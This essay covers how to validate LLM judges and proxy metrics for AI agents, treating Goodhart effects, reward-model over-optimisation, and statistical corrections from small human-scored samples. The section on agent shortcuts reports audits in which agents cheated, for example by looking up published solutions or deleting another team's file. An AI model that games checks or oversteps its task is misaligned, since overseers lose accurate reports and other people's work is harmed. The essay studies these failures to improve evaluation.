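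The test also requires the same people to label every output, which is hard to arrange when one judgement takes an hour. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It draws three human verdicts on each output, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether the group's agreement falls by more than a small margin. Across 18 newer models and 20 datasets, the judges passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tested, or 47.3% when each judge used its best prompt. Whether a judge passed depended most on the dataset. Every judge passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

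Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when chance-corrected agreement among the annotators is below 0.2. In their simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because replacing one noisy verdict with another makes little difference. With agreement that low, a pass would justify replacing the annotators only because their labels were unreliable.

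### When annotators share a blind spot

Both tests use the annotators as the standard, so neither can detect a mistake that all the annotators make. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts, the ideal judge under their measure always gives the majority verdict, even when the majority is wrong.

The test can even reject the better of two judges. Suppose 10 of the 100 transcripts contain an invented action like Dana's refund review, and all three annotators miss all 10. One judge also misses all 10, and another catches them all. On the other 90, both judges do exactly as well as the annotators. The first judge passes easily. The second disagrees with the group on the 10 transcripts where the group is mistaken, which puts it 10 points behind every annotator, so it fails with an allowance of 0.1.

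The Amazon study of customer-service conversations comes close to a real example, since its LLM judges closely reproduced satisfaction ratings that carried no information about whether the agent had completed the task. Omar and colleagues describe a bias shared by people and models as a limitation of every test that relies on human annotations. When they simulated such a bias, a judge that made more random errors than people do still rarely passed their test, but this doesn't show that the shared bias is harmless.

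Finding a blind spot that annotators share takes evidence from outside the group. Omar and colleagues had this for one dataset of small photographs, whose correct labels were known. The annotators were right 94% of the time. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test worked well on a dataset where people were nearly always right. For an agent, the outside evidence could be a verified outcome, such as whether the refund request exists, or a set of transcripts in which the developer has planted false claims.

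### Validating the judge on the study's own agents

Agreement figures also depend on the outputs that the judge and the people scored. Take again the judge that passes a fifth of bad outputs and fails a tenth of good ones, whichever agent it scores. Its apparent quality still changes with the quality of the agent:

| Share of outputs that are good | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of the judge's fails that are really bad |
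|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.70 | 89% |
| 80% | 88% | 0.65 | 67% |
| 95% | 89.5% | 0.39 | 30% |

As the agent improves, raw agreement rises, kappa falls, and most of the judge's fail verdicts become false alarms. A developer who measured a kappa of 0.70 on last year's agent, which got half its tasks right, would be wrong to expect the same kappa on this year's better agent. A validation set that mixes excellent work with obvious failures also makes a judge look better than it is at separating two competent agents.

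In practice the error rates change too. Using the same prompt, Im's judge matched the benchmark on 48.8% of airline conversations with one agent and 68.3% of retail conversations with the other. The kind of criterion can matter even more. *SecRespond* (2026) tests agents on investigating and repairing a computer system after a break-in, and divides the work into narrow checkpoints. A security expert graded 10 runs on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the scores from a panel of three LLM judges. The weighted kappa between the expert and the panel, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.94. Only one expert took part, so the figure doesn't show how far experts agree with each other, but it is much higher than anything Im found on customer service. Even so, it doesn't justify trusting the same judges to decide whether an airline's agent followed the refund policy.

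The sample that people score should therefore come from the study, with the same tasks, rubric and agents. If the study compares two agents, the researcher also needs to measure agreement separately for each, because the judge's bias may differ between them. This takes more human scores than measuring overall agreement. With 50 transcripts from each agent and agreement near 85%, the difference between the two agreement figures has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a sample of that size would reveal only a large difference.

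## Whether a proxy survives being optimised against

Even careful validation on the study's own agents only shows how well the proxy scores them before anyone has used it to improve them. Developers then train agents on the score, rewrite their instructions until it rises, or build many versions and keep the highest scorer. Each of these methods puts optimisation pressure on the proxy, because it favours whatever raises the score, including the proxy's mistakes. A proxy that ranked the original agents well may therefore rank badly the agents developed using its scores.

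In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart argued that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once people try to use it to control something. Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why the relationship breaks or how much pressure a given proxy can take. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes the idea more precise by separating four mechanisms, which often occur together.

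### Four mechanisms

Regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect proxy. The score equals quality plus some error, so choosing the highest score selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score. If a developer tries 100 versions of an airline agent's instructions and keeps the one an LLM judge scores highest, that version is probably good, but its score probably overstates how good it is.

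In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves agents outside the range where anyone has compared the proxy with quality. Among ordinary help-desk replies, longer ones may explain more, so a judge that rewards length does little harm. But an agent trained on that judge's scores may write several screens of text when a customer would have preferred two sentences. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

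Causal Goodhart occurs when a developer changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect quality. In the Amazon study, a proxy that recorded whether the conversation ran to its end closely tracked task success across deliberately degraded agents. But telling a working agent to close every conversation promptly would improve its score on this proxy without resolving more requests.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that acts on the proxy for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras, though the story may be untrue. A developer who rewards a coding agent for passing tests creates a similar incentive. If the agent can make the tests pass without doing the work, training may reinforce that behaviour instead.

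### The best of a hundred candidates

The regressional effect is easy to calculate if quality and the proxy are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and average quality rises in a straight line with the proxy score. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, and a correlation of ρ between them, the expected quality of a candidate with proxy score *s* is

E[quality | *s*] = ρ × *s*

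The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If ρ is 0.8, the candidate with that score has an expected quality of 0.8 × 2.5, or about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing by true quality would have given 2.5, so choosing by the proxy gives four-fifths of the possible improvement.

Suppose the 100 versions of the airline agent have true pass rates averaging 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the errors in their measured rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured rates then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 points and a correlation of 4/5 = 0.8 with the true rates. The version with the highest measured rate will score 72.5% on average, but its true rate will average only 68%. Testing each version on about 270 tasks produces errors of this size by chance, even if every verdict is correct.

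A developer who knows these two standard deviations can correct for the effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by quality's share of the total variance, which here is 12.5 × 16/25 = 8 points. The developer can also test the winner again on new tasks, which will reveal the true 68% if the errors came from chance. But if the judge scored that version too high because of its writing style, it will do the same on the new tasks.

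If the proxy's errors are normally distributed, trying more candidates always raises the winner's expected quality, even though the gap between its score and its quality also grows.

### Errors with heavy tails

Large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution. In a heavy-tailed one they are much more common, and they can dominate the top of a ranking. As an invented example, suppose that one candidate in 1,000 has found a loophole that puts its score above every honest candidate's, although its quality is only average. For everyone else, the correlation is still 0.8. Quality is again in standard deviations above the mean:

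| Candidates tried | Winner's expected quality without the loophole | Chance that at least one candidate uses it | Winner's expected quality with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 1% | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 63% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

When the proxy has the loophole, trying more candidates helps at first but eventually erases the whole gain. Validating the proxy beforehand would probably have missed the loophole, because a random sample of 100 candidates has a 90% chance of containing none that use it.

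Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, model the proxy as the sum of quality and an independent error, and consider only candidates that score above a threshold. They prove that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, the expected quality of these candidates falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score is almost certainly due to the error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

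The same paper shows that a common safeguard can fail. Developers often penalise a model during training for its KL divergence, which measures how far its distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can behave almost exactly as before but, very rarely, produce an output with an extremely high score. These rare outputs can make its average score arbitrarily high while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

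El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They show that the strong form can occur when the proxy's errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has. As a rough guide for such errors, they suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and quality. This limit is the top 75% at a correlation of 0.8 and about the top half at 0.9. Picking the best of 100 candidates would need a correlation of 0.99995.

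These limits would rule out most uses of a proxy if real errors were heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences. The scores of tens of thousands of texts looked mostly light-tailed, and even a deliberate search for high-scoring strings gained little. But the test didn't include tool use, and the reassuring results require error to be independent of quality, which probably isn't true in practice.

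Many agent tests give only a pass or a fail, so no single run can earn a very large score. This cap limits how far a rare loophole can raise an agent's average. The cap doesn't help if the agent learns to use the loophole on every task, or if a developer picks the agent that already does.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how quality changes as optimisation pressure increases. Human raters would have been too expensive, so they ran a simulation in which a reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced people and defined "true" quality. They trained smaller reward models on its choices as proxies, then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

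True quality first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and quality starting at zero, the curves were

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-*n*, quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, equivalent to choosing among about 1,400 answers. Quality returns to its starting level at *d* = 5. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

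Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks and less over-optimisation, but training a proxy on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was almost useless. Penalising KL divergence worked no better than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which answers move away from those the proxy saw in training.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, in methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well. The evidence therefore supports a rise and fall more strongly than it supports the logarithm in the formula.

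The 2022 study had no clean formula for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in quality can be no larger than

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, *K* is the KL divergence, *M* is the number of human comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. The limit grows with the square root of *K*, as Gao and colleagues had observed, until the information in the comparisons runs out. Past that point, more optimisation adds only risk. Data are a slow remedy: going from 1,000 relevant comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%.

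The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the standard, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest quality each proxy reached grew roughly with √log *M*. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but linear or √*M* growth fitted badly.

All three studies use a model to define true quality, so none measures how much optimisation a proxy can withstand before people would notice a decline in quality. They also cover only single answers. Gao and colleagues expected their formulas to miss adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates the proxy, because the models of 2022 were too weak to do this. They warned that the formulas might stop holding once models could.

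### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers ran into the causal problem decades earlier. Waiting for patients to die or recover makes a trial slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were at greater risk of sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths.

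According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo. The organisers stopped it early after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Deaths from irregular heartbeats were 3.6 times as common. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended early for similar reasons.

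The link between extra heartbeats and death was real, and a larger study of untreated patients would only have confirmed it. Researchers could discover the harm only by giving people the drugs and counting deaths. Similarly, a correlation between proxy and quality among existing agents doesn't show how a change made to raise the proxy will affect quality.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a valid surrogate would need. *Informed decision‐making* quotes the definition, under which a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate must also be a valid test for an effect on the true endpoint. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists:

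1. The treatment improves the true outcome.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true outcome are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The drugs in CAST met the second condition but not the first. They also violated the principle behind the fourth, because they affected survival in a way that the count of extra heartbeats didn't capture.

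For an agent, the treatment is a change such as new instructions or further training, and the fourth condition becomes

P(quality | score, version) = P(quality | score)

The share of good outputs at any given score must be the same before and after the change. If 80% of the old version's passing code was usable but only 60% of the new version's is, the amount of usable work may fall even as the pass rate rises. METR's maintainers found this kind of difference between GPT-5 and the newest Claude models.

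The condition is hard to establish. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for planning trials, describes Prentice's criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. One difficulty is that the fourth condition requires evidence that an effect is absent, and a small study can easily miss an effect. If people review 50 passing outputs from each version and about 80% are usable, the difference has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so they could well miss a 10-point drop. A satisfactory result also applies only to the change they tested.

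CAST enrolled a narrow, high-risk group, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors went too far in applying its result to patients with other heart conditions. Similarly, a proxy that fails when agents are trained heavily to maximise it may still be adequate for choosing between two sets of instructions that nobody wrote with the proxy in mind.

### How often agents take shortcuts

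Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies an automatic check without properly doing the task. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares current models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. Rates for the 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest rates. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

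A single scenario in which an agent always cheats adds 4 points to its rate, so the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (1.1%) means little. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for one scenario to explain. Cheating is also defined more broadly than fooling a scorer. It includes overstepping the limits of the task, as when an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The rates therefore don't directly measure the share of passes that are false accepts.

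In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 logs. With the standard instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Excluding those passes, the success rate was 26.1%. Because cheating inflated some models' scores by up to five times while one model didn't cheat at all, ranking agents by these scores could easily put them in the wrong order.

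Earlier audits found much less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, detected it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. NIST used older data collected for other purposes. People confirmed every reported case, but NIST warned that its review tool could have missed others. The rate of cheating depends on the models, the tasks, the access that agents have and how hard the auditors look, so the rate on one benchmark is a poor guide to the rate on another.

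### Hidden tests, new proxies and log review

Defenders of automatic scoring can reply that these faults come from badly protected tests. Their most familiar remedy is to hide the tests, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor its work to them and guards against leaked solutions. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to guard against such leaks. If developers use both visible and hidden tests, an agent that does much better on the visible ones has probably adapted to them.

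An agent's beliefs about the scoring also matter. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. Kouremetis found that stricter instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the stricter wording made four models cheat more.

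Replacing the proxy from time to time should reduce extremal Goodhart, because each new proxy is trained on the current agent's outputs. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, splitting the same amount of training into *k* rounds, each with a new proxy, adds β*d* log *k* to the final quality, or about 1.4β*d* for four rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay constant across rounds, and they did not test it. New proxies of the same kind do not change the regressional loss.

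Using several proxies at once can also help. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation, though in one of them some over-optimisation remained. As with panels of LLM judges, the benefit depends on the proxies making different mistakes.

Log review can find shortcuts that hidden tests miss, because it examines how an agent passed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs during a benchmark. A useful log includes the agent's reasoning where possible, since its intentions often show there before it acts. It should also include what the grader saw, the rubric and the grader's decision, so that a reviewer can tell whether the output was bad or the grader misjudged it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI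 systems* (2026) recommends starting with a specific question, such as whether the evaluation worked as intended.

Reading thousands of logs usually requires another model. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has an LLM monitor read each run and flag any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cases of cheating that people had identified. They still treat its counts as lower bounds, because it may miss some cheating. Even so, review can change a result substantially, as it did in the Dreadnode audit, which reduced the average score by more than a third.

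Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading if agents can see each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, against 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work). A developer who runs teams of agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record as well as exclude them from the score.

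These safeguards can also be optimised against. If the log reviewer's verdicts count towards an agent's reward, the reviewer is part of the proxy, and training may produce shortcuts that it doesn't recognise. If a developer uses hidden tests to choose among the 100 versions of the airline agent, the winner will again score 72.5% when its true score is 68%, even though no agent has seen the tests. To measure the winner fairly, the developer needs tasks that weren't used to choose it.

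## Whether a small human-scored sample can correct a proxy

Testing the winner on new tasks does not remove the proxy's bias. People could score every new run (one attempt by the agent at one task), but that takes a lot of expert time. Instead, the developer can score every run with the proxy and have people score a random sample too. The runs scored both ways show how far off the proxy's average is, and the developer corrects for the difference.

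Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed and named the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They showed that it gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the model making the predictions, which in an evaluation is the proxy. The developer therefore doesn't need to know why the proxy makes mistakes, but more accurate verdicts give narrower intervals.

### The corrected pass rate

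Let *s* be the proxy's verdict on a run and *h* the human verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For any set of runs, the average of *h* equals the average of *s* plus the average of *h* − *s*. The proxy can supply the first of these averages cheaply from *N* runs. The second needs human scores, and the developer estimates it from *n* separate runs that both have scored:

corrected rate = mean of *s* over *N* runs + mean of (*h* − *s*) over *n* runs

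If the *n* runs are a random sample, the second term removes the proxy's bias on average, however large the bias is. Because the two sets of runs are separate, their variances add:

variance = Var(*s*)/*N* + Var(*h* − *s*)/*n*

Suppose a proxy passes 70% of 2,000 runs. On 200 other runs, drawn at random from the same tasks and agent, the verdicts are:

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
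| Proxy passes | 104 | 36 | 140 |
| Proxy fails | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 110 | 90 | 200 |

The 36 false accepts, minus the 6 false rejects, add 30 runs to the proxy's pass count, which raises its pass rate by 15 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is therefore 70% − 15% = 55%.

For the standard error, each false accept counts as a difference of −1, each false reject as +1 and each agreement as 0. The squared differences average 42/200 = 0.21. Subtracting the square of the mean difference (0.15² = 0.0225) gives a variance of 0.1875. The proxy's verdicts have a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The standard error is then √(0.21/2,000 + 0.1875/200), or about 3.2 points.

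The 200 human scores alone also give a pass rate of 55%, with a standard error of 3.5 points. So nearly all of the estimate's accuracy comes from the human scores. They remove a 15-point bias, and the 2,000 proxy verdicts then reduce the standard error by 0.3 points, about as much as 37 more human scores would. Running the proxy on a million more tasks would reduce the standard error only to 3.1 points, because most of the uncertainty is in the size of the correction.

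The correction can even make the estimate less precise. With 45 false accepts and 15 false rejects, the proxy would still be 15 points too generous, but the standard error would be 3.9 points, worse than that of the human scores alone. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected rate and the human-only rate, with weight λ on the corrected one. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* notes, the result is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the metric is biased. The best weight is

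λ = Cov(*h*, *s*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × Var(*s*))

In the original example this is 0.135/0.231, or about 0.58, and the standard error falls to 2.9 points. That is as precise as about 294 human scores, compared with 237 without the weighting. The developer has to estimate λ from the same small sample, so the gain may be a little smaller.

### Correcting with the judge's two error rates

An older correction comes from epidemiology. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen showed how to estimate the share of a population with a disease from a screening test that makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges. It uses the judge's sensitivity, the share of good runs that it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad runs that it fails. If θ is the true pass rate, the judge passes good runs at one rate and bad runs at another:

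proxy pass rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (proxy pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, sensitivity is 104/110 = 0.945 and specificity is 54/90 = 0.6, so θ = 0.30/0.545 = 55%. The two methods give the same estimate because the proxy passed 70% of both the human-scored runs and the 2,000. If it had passed 72% of the 2,000, the prediction-powered estimate would be 57% and the Rogan–Gladen estimate 58.7%.

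They differ more in precision. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a variance formula for this correction. By that formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimate has a standard error of 5.1 points, about what 94 human scores alone would give. The developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge and using all 200 human scores. The correction uses those scores only to estimate the judge's two error rates and ignores the fact that 110 of the 200 runs were good. It then divides by 0.545, which nearly doubles the remaining error.

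Lee and colleagues worked out when this correction is more precise than using the same number of human scores alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs and there are unlimited outputs to score, its accuracy has to be at least about 85%, and 85% is enough only when the true pass rate is 50%. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise for true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on chatbot comparisons from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

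The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it can remain accurate when the agent's success rate changes. Suppose a new version of the agent succeeds on 80% of runs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will pass 83.6%. Subtracting the old 15-point bias gives 68.6%, which is 11.4 points too low, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 80%. Lee and colleagues recommend it for this reason. Human-scored samples are often collected once and reused, while the systems under test keep changing.

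Both corrections are far better than none. In the same researchers' simulations, with a judge that had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval computed from raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

### A limit on what a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked whether a cleverer correction could save many more human scores. They proved that, for pass-or-fail scores, no unbiased method can beat the weighted prediction-powered estimate. Even with unlimited proxy verdicts, its precision is at most that of

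*n* / (1 − ρ²)

human scores, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and human verdicts. In the worked example ρ² is 0.35, so the 200 human scores can never be worth more than about 308.

Their main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of human scores needed. The proof assumes that the human-scored outputs are a random sample and that the method uses only the verdicts, with no model of which tasks are harder to judge.

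Suppose, for example, that an agent succeeds on 90 runs out of 100, and the judge is wrong about ten of the 100. Even if the judge catches all ten failures, its ten mistakes are successful runs that it marks as failures, so half of its fail verdicts are wrong. In this case ρ² is 0.44, so each human score used with the judge is worth at most 1.8 human scores used alone.

The condition compares the judge's agreement with the agent's success rate, so a judge can become less useful simply because the agent improves. Take again a judge that passes a fifth of bad outputs and fails a tenth of good ones:

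| Agent's true pass rate | Judge's agreement with people | ρ² | Most that each human score can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 0.49 | 1.98 |
| 80% | 88% | 0.43 | 1.75 |
| 95% | 89.5% | 0.20 | 1.25 |

Only the last row meets the theorem's condition, but the saving is below a factor of two in all three rows. The loss at a 95% pass rate matters less than it seems, because pass rates near 100% also vary less from sample to sample. At 95%, 200 human scores alone would have a standard error of 1.5 points.

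Dorner and colleagues also estimated the largest possible savings factor on real data. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor was always below two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped somewhat, but the factor stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. They add that earlier studies of LLM judges rarely found gains above 50%. The gain was around 10% with the word-overlap metrics of 2018.

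These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem doesn't depend on the models. A newer judge can exceed the limit of two only if it is right more often than the agent succeeds. That is plausible where checking the work is much easier than doing it. For example, a judge can check the records to see whether an airline's agent really referred a case to another team, which is easier than handling the whole call. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the agent, the limit rises to four, though the actual factor can be lower. In the worked example, the judge is wrong on 21% of runs and the agent fails on 45%, so the limit is 4.3, but the actual correlation allows a factor of only 1.54.

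The same paper shows why each agent needs its own correction. If a judge agrees with people 90% of the time, its bias on a given agent can be up to 10 points in either direction. Without further assumptions, its raw scores reliably rank two agents only if those scores are more than 20 points apart. In an extreme case, a model supplies the answer key for yes-or-no questions, and the models being tested correctly answer every question it does, plus others. Each extra correct answer is then marked wrong, so the ranking is exactly reversed.

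### How many human scores are needed

The limit also gives a way to plan the sample. For a true pass rate near 55% and plenty of proxy verdicts, the number of human scores needed for a margin of error *m* (half the width of a 95% confidence interval) is about

*n* = 1.96² × 0.55 × 0.45 × (1 − ρ²) / *m*²

| Margin of error | People only | With the example's proxy (ρ² = 0.35) | With a better proxy (ρ² = 0.6) |
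|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 95 | 62 | 38 |
| 5 points | 380 | 247 | 152 |
| 3 points | 1,056 | 686 | 423 |

With the mediocre proxy, a 5-point margin requires 133 fewer human scores. If each score takes 68 minutes, as in Zhou, Woo and colleagues' study of evaluation packages, that saves about 150 hours of expert time. The saving is worthwhile, but the developer still has to pay for 280 hours.

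*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) turned simulations of this kind into rules of thumb. A judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4, because each human score is then as informative as about 1.5 would be without the judge. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6. Below a ρ² of about 0.2, the judge adds so little that the developer should analyse the human scores alone. The proxy in the example, with a kappa of 0.56, falls between the two thresholds.

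Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores for each agent or condition, and the accompanying software does not report a corrected result from fewer than 15. These are minimums for the statistical method to work properly. With 30 human scores and the example's proxy, the margin of error would still be about 14 points.

Comparing two agents takes more human scores than evaluating one. With 200 human scores for each agent and a proxy like the one in the example, the difference between their corrected rates has a standard error of about 4.1 points, so only a lead of 8 points or more would be clear. Having people score the same tasks for both agents usually reduces the standard error.

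A small sample of human votes can be enough to show which of two systems people prefer, if the preference is clear. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) took 23 pairs of systems in which people clearly preferred one, and repeatedly drew smaller samples of the votes. On 15 pairs, 25 human votes were enough to identify the preferred system in at least 95% of draws. Another seven pairs took 50 votes and one took 100. Two LLM judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, so their verdicts were less noisy than people's votes. But three other judges, Sonnet, Opus and Luna, failed to identify the system people preferred on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, at any sample size tested. On those pairs, the judge either preferred the other system or split its verdicts too evenly, and a developer without human votes could not have known this.

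All these figures are for one human score per run. With a fixed number of scores, scoring each run once gives the best estimate of a pass rate, because a second score on the same run adds less information than a first score on a new one. But single scores don't measure how much people disagree, which the developer needs to know to decide whether the judge is as good as a person.

Having too few runs scored by two people can easily lead to the wrong decision. Suppose two people would agree on 85% of runs, while the judge agrees with a person on 79%. If only 25 of the 200 runs have a second human score, the measured agreement between people has a standard error of 7 points, and the judge has about a 22% chance of looking at least as good as a second person. With 100 such runs, the chance is about 10%.

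Omar and colleagues report that around 100 annotated items are often enough for their test of whether a judge can replace a human annotator, but even that many can be hard to get. Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025), in *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, describe this problem at IBM, where models help to modernise software written in old languages such as COBOL. Experts and human-scored examples are both scarce, and the researchers warn of a circular process in which unvalidated judges decide which models are good.

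### When the correction fails

The most basic requirement is that the human-scored runs are a random sample. Suppose reviewers choose short transcripts because they are quicker to read, and the proxy makes fewer mistakes on those. If they find 16 false accepts in 200 runs instead of 36, the correction shrinks to 5 points and the estimate rises to 65%, although the true rate is 55%. The standard error also falls, to 2.5 points, so the biased estimate appears more precise than one from a random sample would.

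Sampling some runs more heavily is safe if the developer decides the proportions in advance and weights the results to match. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes assigning more human ratings to the kinds of output on which the judge predicts them poorly. In the worked example, the proxy is wrong on 26% of the runs it passes and 10% of those it fails, so reviewers should score a larger share of the passes than of the fails. The gain is tiny because 70% of a simple random sample would be passes anyway. The approach should help more when the judge's mistakes are concentrated in a small, identifiable group of tasks.

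A random sample also stops being a fair test if the developer has used it to improve the judge. Arawjo warns that reading the disagreements and adjusting the judge's prompt is enough to cause this. The judge will then agree with people more often on those 200 runs than on the other 2,000, and the correction will be too small. The developer needs one set of human scores for improving the judge and another for correcting its scores.

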